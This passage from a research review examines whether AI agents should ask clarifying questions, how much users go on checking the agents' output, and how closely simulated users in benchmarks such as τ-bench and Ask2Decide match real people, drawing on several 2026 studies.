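Writing alone took less time and led to a stronger sense of ownership and better recall than using any of the six slower chatbots. Only the chatbot that asked for a draft gave people a lower workload than writing alone. So if the aim is for people to remember and feel ownership of what they write, these results favour leaving the chatbot out. The memory gains may just reflect how much of the text people wrote themselves. Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs or plant mistakes in the chatbot's replies, so the experiment can't show whether the slower chatbots led to better writing or more careful checking.

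The draft-first chatbot is the closest of the six to an agent that asks clarifying questions, because the user contributes something and then receives a nearly finished text. Chen and Gero suggest that an early contribution may not be enough to keep people involved once the model takes over. This would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that people checked less after giving their preferences, but it seems to conflict with the meal experiment, where choosing first was one of the designs that reduced overreliance. Perhaps the meal choice gave people something to compare with the AI's advice, whereas the draft-first chatbot built on what they had written, so they had less reason to notice a disagreement.

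### Adding a check after the answer

Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents keep asking clarifying questions but also ask users, after giving the answer, to compare the plan with their requirements. In the smart-lock case, the agent could ask, "You need the lock working within a week. Do these delivery dates allow that?" They also suggest that the agent check most carefully the parts it asked about, since users are likely to check those least. An agent that finds the late bracket can then correct the plan without troubling the user. They tested neither idea in their experiment, and a question after every answer could tire users as too many warnings do.

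Making the check optional would reduce the burden but might miss the people who need it most. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), people high in need for cognition were more than twice as likely as others to request optional AI help. The researchers trained a program to choose the kind of support for each decision, such as a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone or help on request. The program based its choice on the AI's certainty, the person's performance so far and their need for cognition. In experiments with 316 and 964 people who chose exercises for others, the version trained for accuracy led to more correct decisions than any fixed kind of support.

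The same work raises a problem that more thinking time may not solve. People sometimes accept wrong advice because they have read a misleading explanation carefully and found it plausible. These users need independent information, such as the supplier's actual delivery date.

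## How far results with simulated users carry over to people

The value of a clarifying question is the value of its answer minus the trouble it causes the user. In a test with a simulated user, a language model supplies the answer. It typically has an exact goal, answers every question and never gets tired, so ten questions cause no more trouble than one. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, for example, any question returned the exact text that the researchers had removed from the instructions, so a vague question worked as well as a precise one.

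Simulators can also make questions look less useful than they are, because a simulated traveller who volunteers every requirement leaves the agent nothing to ask. Results with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate the value of questions, and only a comparison with people can show which.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with people. In it, 451 people in the US and 31 language models played the customer in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The customer gets a written goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and the agent has to achieve it without breaking company policy. A program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

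| Share of the user's turns (%) | People | GPT-4o as the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Suggest trying something else | 8.4 | 19.1 |

People gave information in fragments, often only when the agent asked. One person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three.

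People and simulators also reacted differently to the agent's mistakes. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and suggested that the agent carry on with something else. These examples illustrate the pattern better than the counts do, because the program searched for certain words in all turns, not just those that followed a mistake.

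The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

Simulators also predict people's ratings of the experience poorly. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's. It also answered more favorably than people about using the agent again, but marked the task as successful slightly less often.

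Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its words that came in the first two turns fell from 43 to 38 per cent, closer to the human figure of 32 per cent. However, it expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of turns, compared with 6 per cent for people, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

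Some simulators also get their own goals wrong. According to *MultiVerse* (2026), the developers of τ²-bench found errors in 40 to 47 per cent of conversations with the simulator they inherited from its predecessor, τ-bench. *MultiVerse* therefore confines its simulator to clarification. The simulator answers direct questions from a list of hidden facts and may correct a wrong value that the agent states, but it declines all other questions. Human reviewers found no breach of these rules in 97 of 100 conversations. The rules make the simulator's answers more reliable but don't make it behave more like a person.

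### Which people the simulators fit worst

The choice of simulator can matter more than the effect a researcher wants to measure. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the τ-bench shop tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 8.9-point difference is larger than the best gain from slowing moves in the MultiWOZ simulation.

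They then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those on which the agent always failed with a simulated user to those on which it always succeeded. To measure how well the simulator stood in for a group, they calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with that group at each level. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of human conversations, and would be zero for a perfect stand-in.

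| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error (points) | Success with people (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |

The simulator was the worst fit for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Indian participants. Across all ages, the agent succeeded at 50.6 per cent of tasks for American speakers of the standard dialect and 39.4 per cent for AAVE speakers, a significant difference. All the standard-dialect speakers were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries weren't significant.

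Part of the calibration error is probably due to chance rather than to how people behave, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each. An agent that failed a task in all five runs may have been unlucky, and would probably do a little better in another five with the same simulator. This would help explain why success rates with people were higher than with the simulator on the "impossible" tasks (30.8 per cent) and lower on those with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent (39.0 per cent). A second set of simulated runs would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

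People are also an imperfect standard when they play an assigned role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people, compared with 40 per cent of those with simulators. Some of the people may have misread or forgotten an instruction, which is less likely when the goal is their own.

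### Whether training against a simulator helps people

These comparisons concern an agent's overall success rate. An experiment on clarifying questions or pauses depends on the difference between two agents' success rates, which could still be accurate if the simulator inflates both equally. Studies of training test more directly whether such differences carry over, because they check whether an improvement with simulated users remains with people.

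In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), an assistant's gains with a simulated user barely carried over to people. The researchers trained a small general-purpose assistant against a language model told to act as a user, and its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people did writing tasks, such as a blog post, and compared its replies with those of the untrained assistant, they preferred the trained one only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained another copy against a model that had learned from real users' messages in chat logs. People preferred that copy to the untrained assistant 58 per cent of the time. In all, 283 people took part.

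Real data needs to come from the right setting. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models that did badly on τ-bench, had also learned from chat logs, but people using a general-purpose chatbot rarely have to keep to a script with details such as an order number.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with clarifying questions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When that user answered every question, training raised the share of details the model recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent.

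They also built an impatient simulator, which might stop at any point. If the agent may ask B questions, the probability that this user answers no more than b of them is

P(patience ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

About 35 per cent of these users stop by the fifth of the ten questions allowed. With them, the trained model recovered 69.1 per cent of the details. Training with impatient users didn't help, even when the test users were also impatient.

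76 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to the agent and answering its questions for as long as they liked. In these 456 sessions, the trained model produced significantly closer matches than the untrained one, with fewer questions and in less time. So the trained model's advantage in simulation carried over to people. Both models asked questions, though, so the human study doesn't show that asking is better than not asking. The participants also had a picture to consult, whereas a traveller may not know what they want.

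### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, which tests whether an agent asks people for information that matters. It consists of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and some out-of-date records. An operator, played by a person or a simulator, has the missing facts, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. The agent may ask questions, submit a plan and revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

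A mathematical solver calculates how much each fact matters. A plan's loss, ℓ, is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a limit of 1. The value of a fact is the loss that remains if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds and chooses the safest plan x:

Δ = min over x of max[ℓ(x, fact false), ℓ(x, fact true)]

This resembles the value-of-information rule but uses the worst case instead of probabilities. In a task about blending sweets, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so Δ is zero. The current price of maltose does change the recipe, and Δ is 0.093 once the agent knows everything else. Many tasks include decoys, which sound as important as the useful facts but don't affect the best plan. In one task, the decoy is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

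In the human part of the study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, the people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43 per cent of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulator with the same rules left it out in 7 per cent.

The agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5 per cent of runs with this simulator and 32.9 per cent of runs with people. Here the simulator made the agent look worse, possibly because people revealed slightly more facts per reply. After revisions, the shares of unworkable plans were almost equal, at 6.1 per cent with the simulator and 7.6 per cent with people.

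Tang and colleagues used the sessions to calibrate a second simulator. For each turn, a program draws a type of reply, such as a plain rejection or a correction, at the rates found among nine of the participants. It also draws a length and a maximum number of facts. A language model then picks the facts the agent asked about, and a second call to the model words the reply in the style of real ones. *JumpStarter* (2024) similarly based its simulator's choices on 16 logged sessions.

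The researchers compared each simulator with people on 11 measures, calculating a relative gap by dividing the difference by the human figure. The ordinary simulator left out the correcting fact 7 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for people, a gap of 0.84. The calibrated simulator left it out 48 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.12. Calibration reduced the average gap across all the measures from 0.395 to 0.213. The calibrated simulator may fit new people less well, because this check included the participants whose replies were used to set its rates.

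Making the simulator's replies more humanlike made little difference to the agent's results. On 24 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable 14 times with the ordinary simulator and 16 times with the calibrated one. When the operator gave all the facts at the start, the first plan was unworkable only once or twice.

Four models then attempted all 43 tasks with the calibrated simulator.

| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts learned (%) | Decoys learned (%) | First plan unworkable (%) |
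| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52 | 41 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39 | 32 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43 | 38 | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 98 |

When the models had all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their first plans were unworkable, so the main problem was finding out what was missing. The three models that regularly asked questions obtained 39 to 52 per cent of the useful facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the decoys. This slight lead for useful facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and obtained 37 per cent of the useful facts and 39 per cent of the decoys.

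The rules may understate what these agents could learn from a cooperative person. The operator doesn't answer broad questions such as "Any other constraints?", because one reply could reveal everything. A real dispatcher would probably answer, and might mention the 10:00 deadline first because it is the most troublesome.

### What happens in real conversations

Real users bring their own goals and can leave at any time. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations recorded on Anthropic's Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and gave the researchers only group totals.

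Their "friction" means anything that gets in the way of the user's goal, such as a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or a clarification that causes delay, so it is not the positive kind. They found it in 49.7 per cent of conversations.

| Source of the friction | Share of affected conversations (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides: a vague request that the model misinterprets | 42.0 |
| The model, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6 |
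| The user, almost always through a vague request | 19.4 |

Vague requests therefore played a part in about 61 per cent of the affected conversations, or 30 per cent of all conversations. Clarifying questions could improve roughly 30 per cent of all conversations at most, and probably fewer, because users can't always supply what is missing.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7 per cent of conversations with friction. Of the affected users, 49.7 per cent corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and 61.8 per cent of these conversations ended productively, meaning that the difficulty led to progress such as a clearer request or a better answer. When users asked a clarifying question or otherwise checked for a misunderstanding, 67.1 per cent ended productively. These are correlations, and people may ask such questions when the problem is easier to fix.

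Real users also sounded very different from the simulators. The software rated 81.5 per cent of them as blunt, with no softening language, and 5.6 per cent as polite. Their requests were typically vague, averaging 2.7 on a six-point scale of precision.

Shao and colleagues refined their instructions to the labelling model until it agreed with them completely, but they measured this on the same small samples they had used to find its mistakes, so agreement may be lower on other conversations. The data also exclude Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code. Most importantly for questions about checking, a conversation may show no friction when the user accepts a wrong answer without noticing.

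### What a sound test would need

Each vague task needs a fully specified version as a control. If the agent fails that version too, clarifying questions can't fix the problem. On the larger Ask2Decide tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 even when it had every fact. The controls also show whether an agent asks unnecessary questions. Decoys, which are details the agent doesn't need to ask about, show whether it chooses its questions or asks about everything.

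**A price on each question.** Ask2Decide limits the operator to 15 messages but charges nothing for using them. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by having its simulator attach a cost level to each reply, with the highest level reserved for refusing to answer. Researchers who don't want to choose a price can report the break-even point instead:

break-even price = (success with questions − success without) / questions asked

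In the bug-report experiment, CLARITI gained 14.4 points of success with three questions per report, or 4.8 points per question. GPT-5 needed 5.1 questions to gain 13.2 points, or 2.6 points per question. The questions were worth asking if these gains outweighed the trouble of answering them. That trouble has to be measured with real people, for example by how long they take to answer and when they give up. It will also vary with the task. On Claude.ai, conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for trivial ones, which may mean that people will put up with more questions when a mistake would be serious.

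Researchers could randomly assign people to an agent that asks clarifying questions, one that states its assumptions or one that acts at once. Ideally, the people would have their own goals, since someone reading an assigned goal from a card has no reason to reconsider it. A simulator can imitate part of this reconsideration. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) includes "mind changers", who revise their requirements along the way, but a program determines when they do so instead of the agent's question prompting the change.

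A test with people would need about 900 independent conversations with each version of the agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 6.4 points, the best one on MultiWOZ. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds.

A test should verify the outcome independently and count the wrong results that users accept, because neither the user's verdict nor an automatic check is enough alone. On τ-bench, people judged the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the database check, or about a quarter of all conversations. Zhou and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness of the check, which can reject a valid solution. But the same disagreement would arise if a customer didn't notice that the agent had exchanged the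 wrong keyboard. Counting such errors is essential when testing clarifying questions, because people who have answered these questions check the result less carefully.
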